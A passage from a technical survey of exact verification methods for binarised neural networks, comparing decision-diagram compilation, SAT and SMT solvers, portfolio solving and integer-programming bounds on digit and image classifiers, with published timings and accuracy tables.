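| 100; 100 | 75.2% | 1.2 | 3.3 | 64 | 734 |
| 784; 100 | 85.1% | 70 | 102 | 1,962 (1 failed) | 5,702 (8 failed) |
| 784; 50, 50, 50, 50 | 87.0% | 36 | 45 | 38 | 272 |

The network with four narrow layers was easier to compile than the one with a single wide layer, although both have 784 inputs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer probably matters most. All four networks are far less accurate than a good digit classifier, so the table doesn't show that the method works on networks people would want to deploy.

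The same tool could compile a network for every possible input only when the network was tiny. With 36 inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons, the diagrams had 153 million nodes in total. With 64 inputs and a single hidden layer of ten neurons, every run exceeded eight hours.

For small regions, checking every image can be faster than compiling a diagram. A ball of radius 4 around a 100-pixel image contains about 4.1 million images, which a program that evaluates a million images a second can check in about four seconds. The diagram takes longer for both of the 100-input networks. For 784 pixels and radius 5, the same program would take 28 days to check all 2.5 trillion images, while the diagram for the four-layer network took 272 seconds.

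Once the diagrams are built, querying them is fast. A third 100-input network had hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons. At radius 4, the diagram for the class it assigned to the original image had 870,294 nodes on average, and counting the diagram's solutions took 0.16 seconds. The class diagrams also show which wrong classes the network chooses. When it misclassified images near one picture of a 0, it usually classified them as 2s.

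Building a diagram from the threshold rules can also be much faster than building it from clauses. Zhang and colleagues tried starting from the long lists of clauses that an approximate counting tool uses. All 12 attempts timed out after eight hours, including one where starting from the threshold rules took 0.33 seconds.

### Learn the diagram by asking questions

In 2019, Shih, Darwiche and Choi instead treated the network largely as a black box. Their program starts with a candidate diagram and improves it using two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network on one input. An equivalence query uses a SAT solver to check whether the diagram and the network agree on every input in the region. If they don't, the solver returns an input where they differ, and the program uses it to refine the diagram.

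This avoids large intermediate diagrams, but it takes many queries. According to Zhang and colleagues, building a diagram with N nodes over m variables requires N equivalence queries and 6N² + N log m membership queries. A 1,000-node diagram therefore requires solving 1,000 SAT problems and running the network about six million times.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on a network from the earlier work. The network has 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, and it distinguishes 0s from 8s with 94% accuracy. For a ball of radius 5 around a drawing of a smiling face, learning took 25,645 seconds and produced 12,297 nodes, while direct compilation took 0.09 seconds and produced 13,127 nodes. The learned diagram is slightly smaller because it can give any answer outside the ball.

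### Smaller diagrams for neurons with a large margin

In *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023) try to build smaller diagrams for individual neurons. They prove a size bound of O((n²/ρ⁴) ln(1/ρ)), where the margin ρ is the smallest distance between the weighted sum and the threshold over all inputs, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. A neuron with a large margin therefore has a small diagram.

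The algorithm grows the diagram from the root, one layer at a time. For each layer, it picks the input that best separates the cases where the neuron fires from those where it does not, then merges nodes with similar proportions of firing cases. It chooses the order of the tests itself and can test an input again in a later layer.

On ten networks with real weights, modelled on those of Shi and colleagues, the final circuits had between 1,595 and 4,963 gates. The older method produced circuits with 3,994 to 6,049 gates, even using the best of 100 random orders. Computing average robustness on sample images also took less time on all ten networks.

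These gains don't extend to BNNs. For a ±1 neuron, the sum changes in steps of two, so the best possible margin is 1/n. The bound then becomes about n⁶ ln n, while the running count takes at most about n²/4 nodes. The algorithm also examines all 2ⁿ inputs of a neuron, which is feasible for the nine-input neurons in these experiments but not for a neuron with 100 inputs.

### Build a network with diagrams inside it

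In recent work, Brassart and Simon accept that compiling a full network is often impractical. For networks with ten hidden neurons and one output, the average compilation time rose from 0.018 seconds with five inputs to 102.5 seconds with 20 and 2,693 seconds with 25. With 15 inputs, increasing the hidden layer from five neurons to 25 raised the time from 0.8 to 957 seconds.

The hybrid model described earlier outputs "yes" whenever any of its networks does, so the large network cannot correct a wrong "yes" from one of the small, compiled networks.

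On a diabetes benchmark, in one of the better training set-ups, three small networks covered 89% as many positive cases as the whole model, but they also answered "yes" on 27% of the negative ones. Overall accuracy was 73%. Brassart and Simon can reduce such errors by penalising a wrong "yes" more heavily during training, but the small networks then cover fewer cases. With a penalty of 25, the networks answered "no" almost every time. A decision can therefore be wrong even when a diagram guarantees that it follows a fairness rule.

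### Variable order

The order of the tests doesn't affect the size of the decision diagram for a single ±1 neuron, since every input counts equally. But it can change the size enormously when variables have different weights or depend on one another.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate OBDDs with the function "x1 equals y1 and x2 equals y2". With 20 such pairs, the diagram has 60 nodes if each x comes directly before its y, because a pair's values no longer matter once they have been compared. If all the x variables come first, the diagram needs more than three million nodes, because it must distinguish every combination of the 20 x values. A layer's diagram can grow in the same way, since it relates inputs to outputs and BNNQuanalyst puts a layer's inputs before its outputs. A small input region limits this growth by leaving fewer combinations to distinguish.

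The order of the tests also affects the diagram's size when the inputs are weighted pixel bits. Suppose a first-layer neuron reads 784 pixels of eight bits each and has a threshold near the middle of its range. A diagram that tests the pixels one after another needs roughly 300 million nodes, because the running sum can have tens of thousands of values. Testing the highest bit of every pixel first, then the second-highest and so on, reduces this to fewer than ten million.

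Finding the best variable order is NP-hard in general. For images, Zhang and colleagues order the pixels row by row. If a diagram grows too large, an order that places inputs close together when the same neurons depend on them may shrink it. The size of an SDD also depends on how the variables are divided into groups.

### Notice memory trouble early

The sizes of the individual neurons' diagrams are a poor guide to whether the combined diagram will fit in memory. Even a neuron with 784 inputs needs at most about 154,000 nodes, but the diagram can grow much larger as the program combines neurons. The program should therefore record the number of nodes after every combination, including intermediate diagrams, because a small final diagram can come from much larger ones. If each added neuron multiplies the size by a similar factor, a few steps are enough to estimate how many neurons the program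 can combine before memory runs out.

Run times on small regions also help to predict run times on large ones. On the network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the sequential version of BNNQuanalyst took 0.8 seconds at radius 2, 29 seconds at radius 3 and 964 seconds at radius 4. Each step multiplied the time by about 35, which predicts about 34,000 seconds at radius 5, or more than nine hours, above the eight-hour limit. At radius 5, two of the ten images timed out and the others took 17,156 seconds on average. Published averages like this one leave out the failed runs, so they make the hardest settings look easier than they are.

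If the forecast is bad, the user can reduce the radius, fix more of the pixels or switch to a solver that looks for a single violation.

If the compilation finishes, the user can check it by adding up the number of inputs in each class's diagram. The total must equal the number of inputs in the region, because each input belongs to exactly one class. In the running example, three inputs receive +1 and one receives −1, which accounts for all four. A different total would mean there is an error, such as a tied input assigned to two classes. The check misses errors that only move inputs from one class to another, so the user should also compare the diagrams with the deployed network on a sample of inputs.

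## Search for a violation with a SAT solver

A decision diagram describes the network's output on every input in the region, even if the user only wants to know whether a bad input exists. A SAT solver searches for one such input. It works on the violation formula introduced earlier, which keeps a variable for every hidden neuron. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the property holds.

### How the solver searches

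Most SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver gives an undecided variable a trial value and then derives everything that follows from it, which is called propagation. For example, if all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true. Eventually the solver either has a value for every variable or reaches a conflict, where some clause contains only false literals. After a conflict, it identifies the trial values responsible, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backtracks. The added clause applies to the rest of the search, so one conflict can rule out many inputs at once.

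### Turn each count into clauses

A standard solver accepts only clauses, so the threshold rules have to be translated. Without extra variables, the condition "at least 50 of these 100 literals are true" needs about 10²⁹ clauses, because every set of 51 literals must contain a true one.

In 2017, Narodytska and colleagues avoided this with a sequential counter. For each i and j, the counter has a variable r(i, j) that is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. This happens in two cases: either the first i − 1 literals already include j true ones, or they include j − 1 and literal i is true as well. For h1 in the running example, the counter consists of four definitions:

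- r(1, 1) = x1
- r(2, 1) = x1 or x2
- r(2, 2) = x1 and x2
- r(3, 2) = r(2, 2), or both r(2, 1) and x3

The last variable is the output of h1. In general the output is r(n, τ), and a typical definition takes four clauses.

Only τ(n − τ + 1) of the counter's variables can affect the output. This is also the number of nodes in the neuron's decision diagram, since both keep the same running count. With n = 100 and τ = 50, the counter needs 2,550 variables and about 10,000 clauses. Jia and Rinard give the encoding size per neuron as O(nb), where b is the bound in the constraint. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives it as O(n), which is correct only if the threshold stays fixed as n grows, but in a fully connected layer the threshold usually grows with n.

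Narodytska and colleagues tested the encoding on digit classifiers with black-and-white inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. Their formulas had 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average. If every pixel could change, the first layer alone would need about 31 million variables. The formulas were smaller, presumably because a change of at most five grey levels turns few black pixels white and so leaves most inputs constant.

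They also tried splitting the formula after the first hidden layer. One solver finds a pattern of hidden outputs that some permitted input produces, and another checks whether that pattern can lead to a violation. If it can't, the second solver identifies a few of those outputs that are enough to exclude a violation, and the first solver then avoids every pattern that contains them.

Suppose we want to prove that the running network outputs +1 whenever x1 is +1. The first solver might return the pattern (+1, +1, +1). Since h1 = +1 and h2 = +1 are enough to make y fire, it can skip all patterns with both. The next pattern might be (+1, −1, −1), which excludes all patterns with h1 = +1 and h3 = −1. The last is (−1, +1, −1), which excludes all patterns with h2 = +1 and h3 = −1. No possible pattern remains, so the property holds. The three excluded combinations are exactly the focal sets of y.

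The following table shows how many of 200 images each method settled within 300 seconds per image. Every pixel could change by up to the stated number of grey levels.

| Images | Limit | Whole formula | Split formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 1 | 180 | 171 |
| Plain digits | 5 | 191 | 188 |
| Rotated digits | 1 | 179 | 197 |
| Rotated digits | 5 | 196 | 198 |
| Digits on a picture background | 1 | 191 | 191 |
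| Digits on a picture background | 5 | 104 | 116 |

Many of these answers were counterexamples. On the digits with a background, the split method proved robustness for 138 images at a limit of 1 but for only 4 at a limit of 5. An integer program settled fewer images in every setting, but it used a basic encoding that Kim and Luedtke, among others, have since strengthened.

### Share partial counts between neurons

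Neurons in the same layer have the same inputs, so their counts often overlap. In the running example, h1 and h2 have the same weights on x1 and x3, so a single counter can count the matches on those two inputs for both neurons. The count for h1 then goes up by one if x2 is +1, and the count for h2 goes up by one if x2 is −1.

Cheng and colleagues call this a factoring. It consists of a set I of neurons and a set J of inputs, where every neuron in I has the same weight on each input in J. The counting over J has to be done for only one of the neurons, which saves (|I| − 1) × |J|, or 2 in this example.

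Finding the factoring with the largest saving is NP-hard. If we choose one neuron, we can draw a graph that links every other neuron to the inputs on which it agrees with the chosen one. A factoring that includes the chosen neuron corresponds to a group of neurons and a group of inputs with every possible link between them, and its saving is the number of links. Finding the two groups with the most links is the maximum edge biclique problem, which is known to be NP-complete, and Cheng and colleagues base their proof on it. They also prove that no polynomial-time method can come arbitrarily close to the best saving unless NP-complete problems have much faster algorithms than any known.

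Their program therefore uses a greedy method. For each neuron, it starts from a single weight, finds the other neurons that share it, and adds all the inputs on which those neurons agree. It keeps the factoring with the largest saving and moves on to the next neuron, without using any weight twice.

They tested the method on digits and traffic signs, asking whether any image could give two classes a high score at once. A class's score is the share of the last hidden layer's outputs that match its weights. Each run had a limit of 90 minutes.

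| Network | Both scores at least | Answer | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 layers of 100 | 60% | Possible | Timeout | 10 min 50 s |
| Digits, 3 layers of 100 | 90% | Impossible | 2 min 5 s | 1 min 0 s |
| Signs, 3 layers of 500 | 40% | Possible | 10 min 48 s | 4 min 19 s |
| Signs, 3 layers of 500 | 60% | Unknown | Timeout | Timeout |
| Signs, 3 layers of 500 | 95% | Impossible | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
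| Signs, 3 layers of 1,000 | 40% | Possible | Out of memory | 9 min 35 s |

Sharing usually helped. The two proofs of impossibility are weak evidence about what the solver can prove, because comparing the last-layer weights of the two classes can settle such a query without a solver. At 95%, a violation is possible only if the weights differ in at most 50 of 500 places. Two unrelated sets of weights would differ in about 250, so the solver's search of over half an hour was probably unnecessary.

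In a later paper, *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020) are less optimistic about sharing. They expect it to help little in standard BNNs because training imposes no pattern on the signs of the weights. Two neurons with random signs agree on about half of their inputs, so sharing counts between such pairs saves about a quarter of the counting. A greedy search can save more by choosing neurons that happen to be similar.

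### Let the solver do the counting

Jia and Rinard extended MiniSat, a widely used SAT solver, so that it accepts a neuron's threshold rule directly. Their solver, MiniSatCS, stores each neuron as one reified cardinality constraint and keeps a running tally of its literals. Let T be the number of inputs already known to match and U the number still undecided. The solver can then draw four kinds of conclusion:

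| What the solver knows | What follows |
|---|---|
| T ≥ τ | The neuron outputs +1 |
| T + U < τ | The neuron outputs −1 |
| The output is +1 and T + U = τ | Every undecided input must match |
| The output is −1 and T = τ − 1 | No undecided input can match |

If a conclusion contradicts a value the solver has already assigned, the solver writes an ordinary clause that explains the conflict, so the rest of the learning procedure works as before.

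In the running example, we can again prove that y is +1 whenever x1 is +1. The solver assumes that x1 = +1 and y = −1. None of the four rules applies yet, so it tries a value for h1:

1. Suppose h1 = −1. It already has one match, x1, so it can't have another. This gives x2 = −1 and x3 = −1.
2. Now h2 matches on x1 and x2, so it fires. No input matches in h3, so h3 is silent.
3. Both h2 and h3 match their weights in y, so y must fire. This contradicts y = −1, and the solver concludes that h1 = +1.
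4. With h1 = +1, y already has one match, so it can't have another. This gives h2 = −1 and h3 = +1.
5. Since h2 already matches on x1 and must stay silent, x3 has to be −1. Since h3 must fire and x1 is a mismatch, x3 has to be +1. This is a contradiction.

No choices remain, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the property holds. The solver needed only one trial value.

A sequential counter leads to the same conclusions about the neurons, but the solver has to work through many intermediate variables to reach them. In Jia and Rinard's tests on convolutional networks, MiniSatCS was between 1.35 and about 5,100 times as fast on average as the other solvers. On one large digit network, it took 0.66 seconds per image, compared with 226 seconds for the original MiniSat with sequential counters. RoundingSat, which handles linear inequalities over 0/1 variables directly, took 34 seconds. MiniSatCS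 thus surpassed the clause encodings of 2017 for deciding whether a violation exists. Yang and colleagues have since built a similar solver that gives shorter conflict explanations and, unlike MiniSatCS, produces proofs that a separate program can check.

Counting inside the solver doesn't remove another weakness, which Narodytska and colleagues describe in their 2020 paper. The solver can infer little about a neuron's inputs from a threshold rule until it knows the neuron's output. If x1 = −1, for instance, h1 could still be either +1 or −1, so x2 and x3 remain open. The solver can conclude that both are +1 only once it knows that h1 = +1. Most hidden outputs are unknown at the start, so the solver may have to try many values before it finds a conflict. Narodytska and colleagues suggest starting at the first or last layer and moving steadily through the network, since the property's conditions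 apply at the two ends.

### Train networks that are easier to verify

If the developer can retrain the network, small changes in training can greatly reduce the solver's work. In 2020, Narodytska and colleagues set every weight close to zero to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding input from the neuron's count. On plain digits, a network with 623,000 weights kept 32,000, and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 96.4%. On pictures of clothing, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 84.1%.

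They also trained the network to favour neurons whose output stays the same under all permitted changes to the input. The encoder can replace such a neuron with a constant. This training fixed the output of about 40% of the neurons on average and made the solver three to six times as fast. With all these modifications, the program settled at least 95% of the images within 100 seconds in all but one setting, whereas without any of them it mostly ran out of its 10 GB of memory or timed out.

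But a network that is easier to verify isn't necessarily more robust. With changes of up to five grey levels, the solver found counterexamples for 13 of 100 digits on one sparse network. When the network was also trained to have more constant neurons, the solver found counterexamples for 43.

Jia and Rinard noticed that removing small weights affects layers unevenly. In a small convolutional network for digits, 81% of all weights were zero, but only 16% in the first layer were. They therefore trained a separate on/off switch for every weight, a method they call BinMask. This raised the share of zeros in the first layer to 91% and hardly changed the share in the whole network. The average solving time fell from 756 to 0.002 seconds, and accuracy from 97.59% to 97.35%.

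A larger network also needed lower thresholds. MiniSatCS writes a neuron as "at most b of these literals are true", so it knows the neuron's output as soon as b + 1 of them are true. A small b makes this happen sooner. It also makes the output easier to predict: if each literal is equally likely to be true or false, the output is most uncertain when b is about half the number of literals. Jia and Rinard added a penalty for values of b above 5 during training, with the following effect:

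| Network trained to resist changes | Average b | Average solving time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no penalty | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.88% |
| Digits, strongest penalty | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.26% |
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.91% |
| CIFAR-10, weakest penalty | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 40.80% |
| CIFAR-10, strongest penalty | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.17% |

The averages without a penalty are too low, because some runs reached the one-hour limit. On CIFAR-10, the weakest penalty already made verification almost instant. Compared with the weakest, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points and raised the share of images with a proof of robustness only from 19.28% to 20.08%. Jia and Rinard nevertheless used the strongest penalty for their main results.

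### How robust the verified networks were

To make a network robust, developers usually train it on images that an attack has altered to cause errors. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the network's error. This is difficult for a BNN because the sign function is flat almost everywhere and gives no direction. Jia and Rinard replaced the sign function with a smooth curve when calculating the direction, and adjusted the curve during training to make the attack as strong as possible. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, this raised the share of images that the network provably classified correctly from 11.13% to 20.08%. Adding counterexamples from the solver to the training images raised the share to 22.55%.

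They compared their networks with real-valued networks of the same design from earlier work by Xiao and others. In the table, "verified" means that the network classifies the image correctly and provably still does under every permitted change. The times include building the formula.

| Images and largest change | Network | Test accuracy | Verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | Large binarised | 97.46% | 91.68% | 0.11 s |
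| Digits, 0.1 | Small real-valued | 98.68% | 94.33% | 5.5 s |
| Digits, 0.3 | Large binarised | 96.36% | 77.59% | 0.12 s |
| Digits, 0.3 | Small real-valued | 97.33% | 80.68% | 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large binarised | 47.35% | 30.49% | 0.18 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small real-valued | 61.12% | 45.93% | 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large binarised | 35.00% | 22.55% | 0.18 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small real-valued | 40.45% | 20.27% | 61 s |

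Jia and Rinard report that verification was 338 to 2,441 times as fast for binarised networks as for real-valued networks of the same size. They took the times for the real-valued networks from the earlier paper, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap. With a limit of 120 seconds, no queries on the binarised networks timed out, while up to 24.1% of those on the large real-valued networks did.

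This reduced accuracy, especially on CIFAR-10. The best binarised network of Courbariaux and colleagues reached about 90% on these images in 2016, without robustness training. Few people would want to use a network with 35% accuracy, even though it is easy to verify.

The results for digits also depend on the coarse input rounding described earlier, which has a step of 0.61. A black pixel can rise to at most 0.3, which rounds back to 0, so changing the black pixels that make up most of a typical digit image has no effect on the network. Any other pixel can reach at most two levels, because the permitted range is narrower than one step. The rounding is part of the defence if the deployed device uses it too, but it also makes the solver's task much smaller.

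Exact verification showed that testing with attacks alone overstates robustness. The large binarised network withstood the gradient attack on 87.90% of digit images with changes of up to 0.3. The solver proved robustness for 77.59% and found counterexamples for the rest, so the attack missed counterexamples for about one image in ten.

The solver could also check two networks in one query. Jia and Rinard combined the small and large digit networks into a system that rejects an image when they disagree, so an attack succeeds only if both networks choose the same wrong class. This was possible for 17.21% of the images, compared with 22.41% for the large network alone, and the solver took an average of 0.003 seconds per query.

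### Networks that are only partly binarised

Some networks combine binarised layers with ordinary ones, whose values a SAT solver can't represent directly. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical search with arithmetic. It extends Marabou, an existing verifier for ordinary networks, to handle the sign function.

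Marabou represents each sign function by two variables, b for the sum and f for the output. It first finds values that satisfy all the linear equations and then corrects any f that has the wrong sign. If the corrections keep undoing one another, it splits the problem into two cases: b ≥ 0 with f = 1, and b < 0 with f = −1.

The solver avoids many of these splits by calculating bounds. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and y is the sum of sign(3x + 1) and sign(−4x + 2). Treated separately, each sign could be −1, which only gives y ≥ −2. Marabou can instead enclose each sign function in a trapezoid and minimise y over all values of x at once, which gives y ≥ −8/9. Since y can only be −2, 0 or 2, it must be at least 0.

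The solver replaces b < 0 with b ≤ −ε, where ε is a small positive number. This weakens the guarantee, because the solver can miss a counterexample with a sum between −ε and 0. Amir and colleagues note that ε has to be small enough for the method to be correct. Any ε below 1 would work in a layer where the sums are whole numbers, but real-valued sums can be arbitrarily close to 0.

They tested the solver on a digit-recognition network with 90% accuracy and six small hidden layers. Using eight processor cores, it settled 458 of 500 queries within 5,000 seconds each. Half of the queries allowed each pixel's brightness to change by 1 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. These limits permit any image, so a counterexample exists unless the network always gives the same answer. The total is therefore weak evidence of how well the solver handles realistic limits.

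The more novel test used a small XNOR-Net, a type of image-recognition network that mixes binarised and ordinary layers. It recognised clothing with 71% accuracy. Marabou settled 203 of 300 queries within two hours each. The 138 proofs took about nine seconds on average, and the 65 counterexamples about 22 minutes. Amir and colleagues describe this as the first formal verification of an XNOR-Net. They left a comparison with SAT solvers to future work.

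### Run several solvers at once

In *Portfolio solver for verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, Kovásznai, Gajdár and Narodytska (2021) run several solvers in parallel and take the first answer, because it is hard to predict which will be fastest on a given query. Their best combination was the SMT solver Z3 with MiniCARD, a SAT solver that counts literals directly.

MiniCARD accepts "at least c of these literals are true" but not a rule that links this count to a neuron's output h. The portfolio program therefore writes "if h is true, at least c literals are true" as a single count, by adding c copies of "not h" to the list of literals. If h is false, the c copies are all true and satisfy the count. If h is true, the copies are all false, so at least c of the original literals must be true. A second count covers the case where h is false.

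On a digit network with the same layer sizes as in the 2017 experiments, the program settled 195, 198 and 200 of 200 images at limits of 1, 3 and 5 grey levels. It ran on an ordinary two-core computer with the same 300-second time limit. The original SAT method had settled 180, 187 and 191, although on a separately trained network. Adding Gurobi, an integer programming solver, slightly lowered the program's totals, perhaps because three solvers had to share two cores.

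The program also compared a network with copies in which Kovásznai and colleagues had flipped a few weights of the last layer. It settled 19 of 20 pairs with two flipped weights and all 20 with five. They highlight its success at finding inputs on which the networks differ. Such a result is easier to interpret than a timeout, but it isn't a proof of equivalence. Kovásznai and colleagues acknowledge that MiniSatCS, which appeared around the same time, might be faster than their portfolio on Jia and Rinard's benchmarks.

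The encoding extends to signals with more than two levels. *Formal verification for quantized neural networks* (Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó, 2023) uses weights of −1, 0 and +1 and signals that can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Four 0/1 variables represent each signal, one for each boundary between neighbouring levels. Each neuron then becomes four threshold rules that count the same literals but have different thresholds.

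They tried this on 20 images of digits, using a network with 91% accuracy and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons. MiniCARD had 20 minutes per query and found a counterexample for every query except one, which timed out with perturbations limited to three grey levels. The method can therefore find violations in such networks, but the experiment produced no proof of robustness.

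## Bound the layers in order, then finish with integer programming

A SAT solver looks for an input that violates the property, while an integer programming solver can calculate the largest margin by which any wrong class outscores the right one. Integer programming solvers also accept whole-number pixel values and limits on the total change directly, whereas SAT solvers need them translated into 0/1 variables. But an integer programming solver needs tight upper bounds on the margin to finish quickly, and the obvious way of writing a binarised network as an integer program gives very loose ones. Analysing the layers one at a time before the main search tightens these bounds a great deal.

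### Two inequalities for each neuron

For a neuron with n inputs, match count M and threshold τ, let h be 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it is silent. The threshold rule becomes

τh ≤ M ≤ (τ − 1) + (n − τ + 1)h.

With h = 1 this becomes τ ≤ M ≤ n, and with h = 0 it becomes 0 ≤ M ≤ τ − 1. The match count M is also linear, because an input x, written as 0 or 1, contributes x if its weight is +1 and 1 − x if its weight is −1. In the example network, n = 3 and τ = 2, so each neuron has the rule 2h ≤ M ≤ 1 + 2h.

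This is a big-M encoding, where M stands for a large constant, not the match count. Each inequality restricts the match count for only one value of h. For the other value, the constant multiplied by h ensures that the inequality holds automatically. The constants τ and n − τ + 1 are the smallest that work. Larger ones also give a correct program, but with worse bounds.

Some published versions allow a neuron either output when its sum is exactly 0. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, and later Lazarus and Kochenderfer, require the sum to be at least 0 if the neuron fires and at most 0 if it is silent. Proofs remain valid because the program still covers everything the network can do, but a counterexample may rely on an output the network would not give. Kim and Luedtke avoid this by rounding the threshold, as in the formula for τ.

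With ten classes there are nine wrong ones, and earlier programs handled each in a separate run. Kim and Luedtke combine the runs. They give each wrong class t a variable zt and require exactly one of these variables to be 1, so the solver chooses the class during the search. The objective then contains products of zt and the last hidden outputs hi. To keep the program linear, they replace each product with a new variable vti, which must be between 0 and zt, and require the vti for each i to add up to hi. These conditions force vti to equal hi for the chosen class and 0 for every other class.

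### Why the bounds are poor

The solver first lets h take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1. This linear relaxation is easy to solve, and its maximum is never below the true one. If the relaxation's maximum is zero or less, the property holds. Otherwise the solver picks a variable with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and bounds each copy separately. This procedure is called branch and bound, and each copy is a node. Poor bounds rule out few nodes, so the solver has to search more of them.

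For a neuron with n = 100 and τ = 50, the rule is 50h ≤ M ≤ 49 + 51h. With 49 matches, h must be 0, but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 0.98. It also allows h = ½ for every M from 25 to 74. The relaxation can therefore fail to determine a neuron's output even when the input is a single known image.

Further layers make this worse. If every output of one layer is ½, every neuron in the next layer has a match count of n/2, whatever its weights. With n = 100 and τ = 50, each neuron's output can then be anything from 1/51 to 1, independently of the others in its layer. After a layer or two, the last hidden layer can take almost any values in the relaxation, so the solver can choose those that most favour the wrong class.

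Kim and Luedtke measured the gap between the relaxation's maximum and the best real solution they found, and expressed it as a percentage of the highest score difference possible if the last hidden layer could take any pattern. The average gap was 131% for hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons, 151% with a third layer of 100, and 179% with a fourth layer of 100. The gap can exceed 100% because the relaxation's maximum may be close to the highest possible difference while the best real solution is negative.

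Ordinary networks have a similar problem. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) points out that a big-M formulation of the ReLU function is not an exact relaxation of even one neuron.

### Earlier integer programs

Khalil and colleagues used their program to attack networks. An attack on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons took 27 seconds on average when each pixel could change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two layers of 200 it took 777 seconds, and when pixels could change by more, most runs reached the 30-minute time limit. They attribute the long running times largely to the weak relaxation.

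They therefore also built a faster search, IProp, which works backwards:

1. Find the last hidden pattern that would most favour the wrong class. Only neurons whose weights differ between the two classes matter.
2. Look for a pattern in the layer before that produces as many of these outputs as possible, and repeat this for each earlier layer.
3. Look for a permitted change to the image that produces as much as possible of the first layer's pattern.
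4. Run the changed image through the network and keep it if the score difference has improved.

A small change to the image usually cannot produce the ideal pattern all at once, so each round keeps the neurons that already have the desired output and tries to flip only a few more, starting with 5% of the layer. With three minutes per image, IProp changed the predicted class more often than a gradient attack on nearly all the networks and limits on the image change tested, but like any attack, it cannot prove that a network is robust.

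Lazarus and Kochenderfer applied a simple big-M program to verification. Their network classified black-and-white digits with 95.6% accuracy. The program proved robustness for 88.2% of images at an l∞ limit of 0.1 and for 61.8% at 0.3. Queries took about 0.2 seconds on average, and none reached the 120-second time limit. The conversion to black and white, discussed earlier, made these queries easier than they sound.

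The times they report for an ordinary network match the figures of Xiao and others in the previous section, so the same caution about hardware probably applies.

In the collision-avoidance test, the binarised controller with 8-bit inputs took 5.7 seconds to verify, about seven times as fast as the ordinary controller, which took 41 seconds. The reported speed-up of about 20 matches only the binarised controller with full-precision inputs, which took 2.4 seconds. But that controller violated the property, so the solver only had to find a counterexample. Both binarised controllers also fitted their training data less well than the ordinary one.

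Other researchers improved the relaxation itself. Han and Gómez (2021), in *Single-neuron convexifications for binarized neural networks*, describe the convex hull of a neuron, which is the tightest relaxation that linear inequalities can give for that neuron on its own. Kim and Luedtke extend the description to any threshold. It has a simple meaning in terms of matches. Take any set J of the neuron's inputs, and let |J| be its size. If the neuron fires, at most n − τ inputs mismatch, so at least |J| − (n − τ) inputs in J match. If it is silent, at most τ − 1 inputs in J match. As inequalities, these are

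matches in J ≥ (|J| − n + τ)h,

matches in J ≤ (τ − 1) + (|J| − τ + 1)h.

The big-M encoding uses only the case where J contains every input. The number of sets J grows exponentially with n, so a program adds only the inequalities that its current fractional solution violates.

Kim and Luedtke retested this on Han and Gómez's networks. With one hidden layer of 32 neurons and one pixel allowed to flip, the hull lowered the relaxation's maximum from 24.5 to 6.2. With two layers of 128 and five pixels, the maximum fell only from 45.0 to 43.3, while the average time rose from 65 to 1,176 seconds. Even the exact hull helps little once a neuron's inputs are fractional. In the example with 100 inputs at ½, it still allows every output from 1/51 to 1.

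Lubczyk and Neto (2024) went further in *Neuron Pairs in Binarized Neural Networks Robustness Verification via Integer Linear Programming* and described the joint hull of two neurons in the same layer. Kim and Luedtke report that the theory covers layers with an even number of inputs, no zero weights and no bias, and that using it tightened the relaxation somewhat, apparently without making verification much easier.

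### Work forwards from the input

For each layer, Kim and Luedtke's own method uses a set that is sure to contain every pattern the layer can produce from the permitted inputs, because the exact set is usually too complicated to write down. Two kinds of fact describe the larger set: a neuron always has the same output, or at least one of two conditions on a pair of neurons holds. These facts are called layerwise bounds because those for each layer are derived only from those already proved for the previous layer. Each subproblem therefore covers a single layer and contains no big-M constants.

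To fix a neuron (prove that its output never changes), the program finds the neuron's smallest and largest possible match counts. The neuron always fires if the smallest count is at least τ and never fires if the largest is below τ.

This needs no solver at first. Suppose the pixels range from 0 to 1 and can change by at most ε in total. Every weight in the first layer is −1, 0 or +1, so a neuron's weighted sum of the pixels can move by at most ε. If the sum on the original image is more than ε from the neuron's threshold, the neuron's output is fixed. In later layers, the program treats the outputs of fixed neurons as known and applies the same two rules that MiniSatCS uses to derive a neuron's output from its known inputs. Fischetti and Jo fixed neurons in ordinary networks in 2018, and Kim and Luedtke credit them with the idea.

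To prove a fact about a pair, the program assumes that one condition fails and checks whether the other could fail too. For "h1 or h2 fires", it limits h1 to fewer than τ matches and finds the smallest number of matches h2 can then have. If that number is at least τ, the fact is true.

The running network shows why pairs matter. Take the property "y is +1 whenever x1 is +1", with x2 and x3 free. As the first section showed, each hidden neuron can then either fire or stay silent, so the program cannot fix any of them and bounds on single neurons prove nothing about y. The pairs are more informative:

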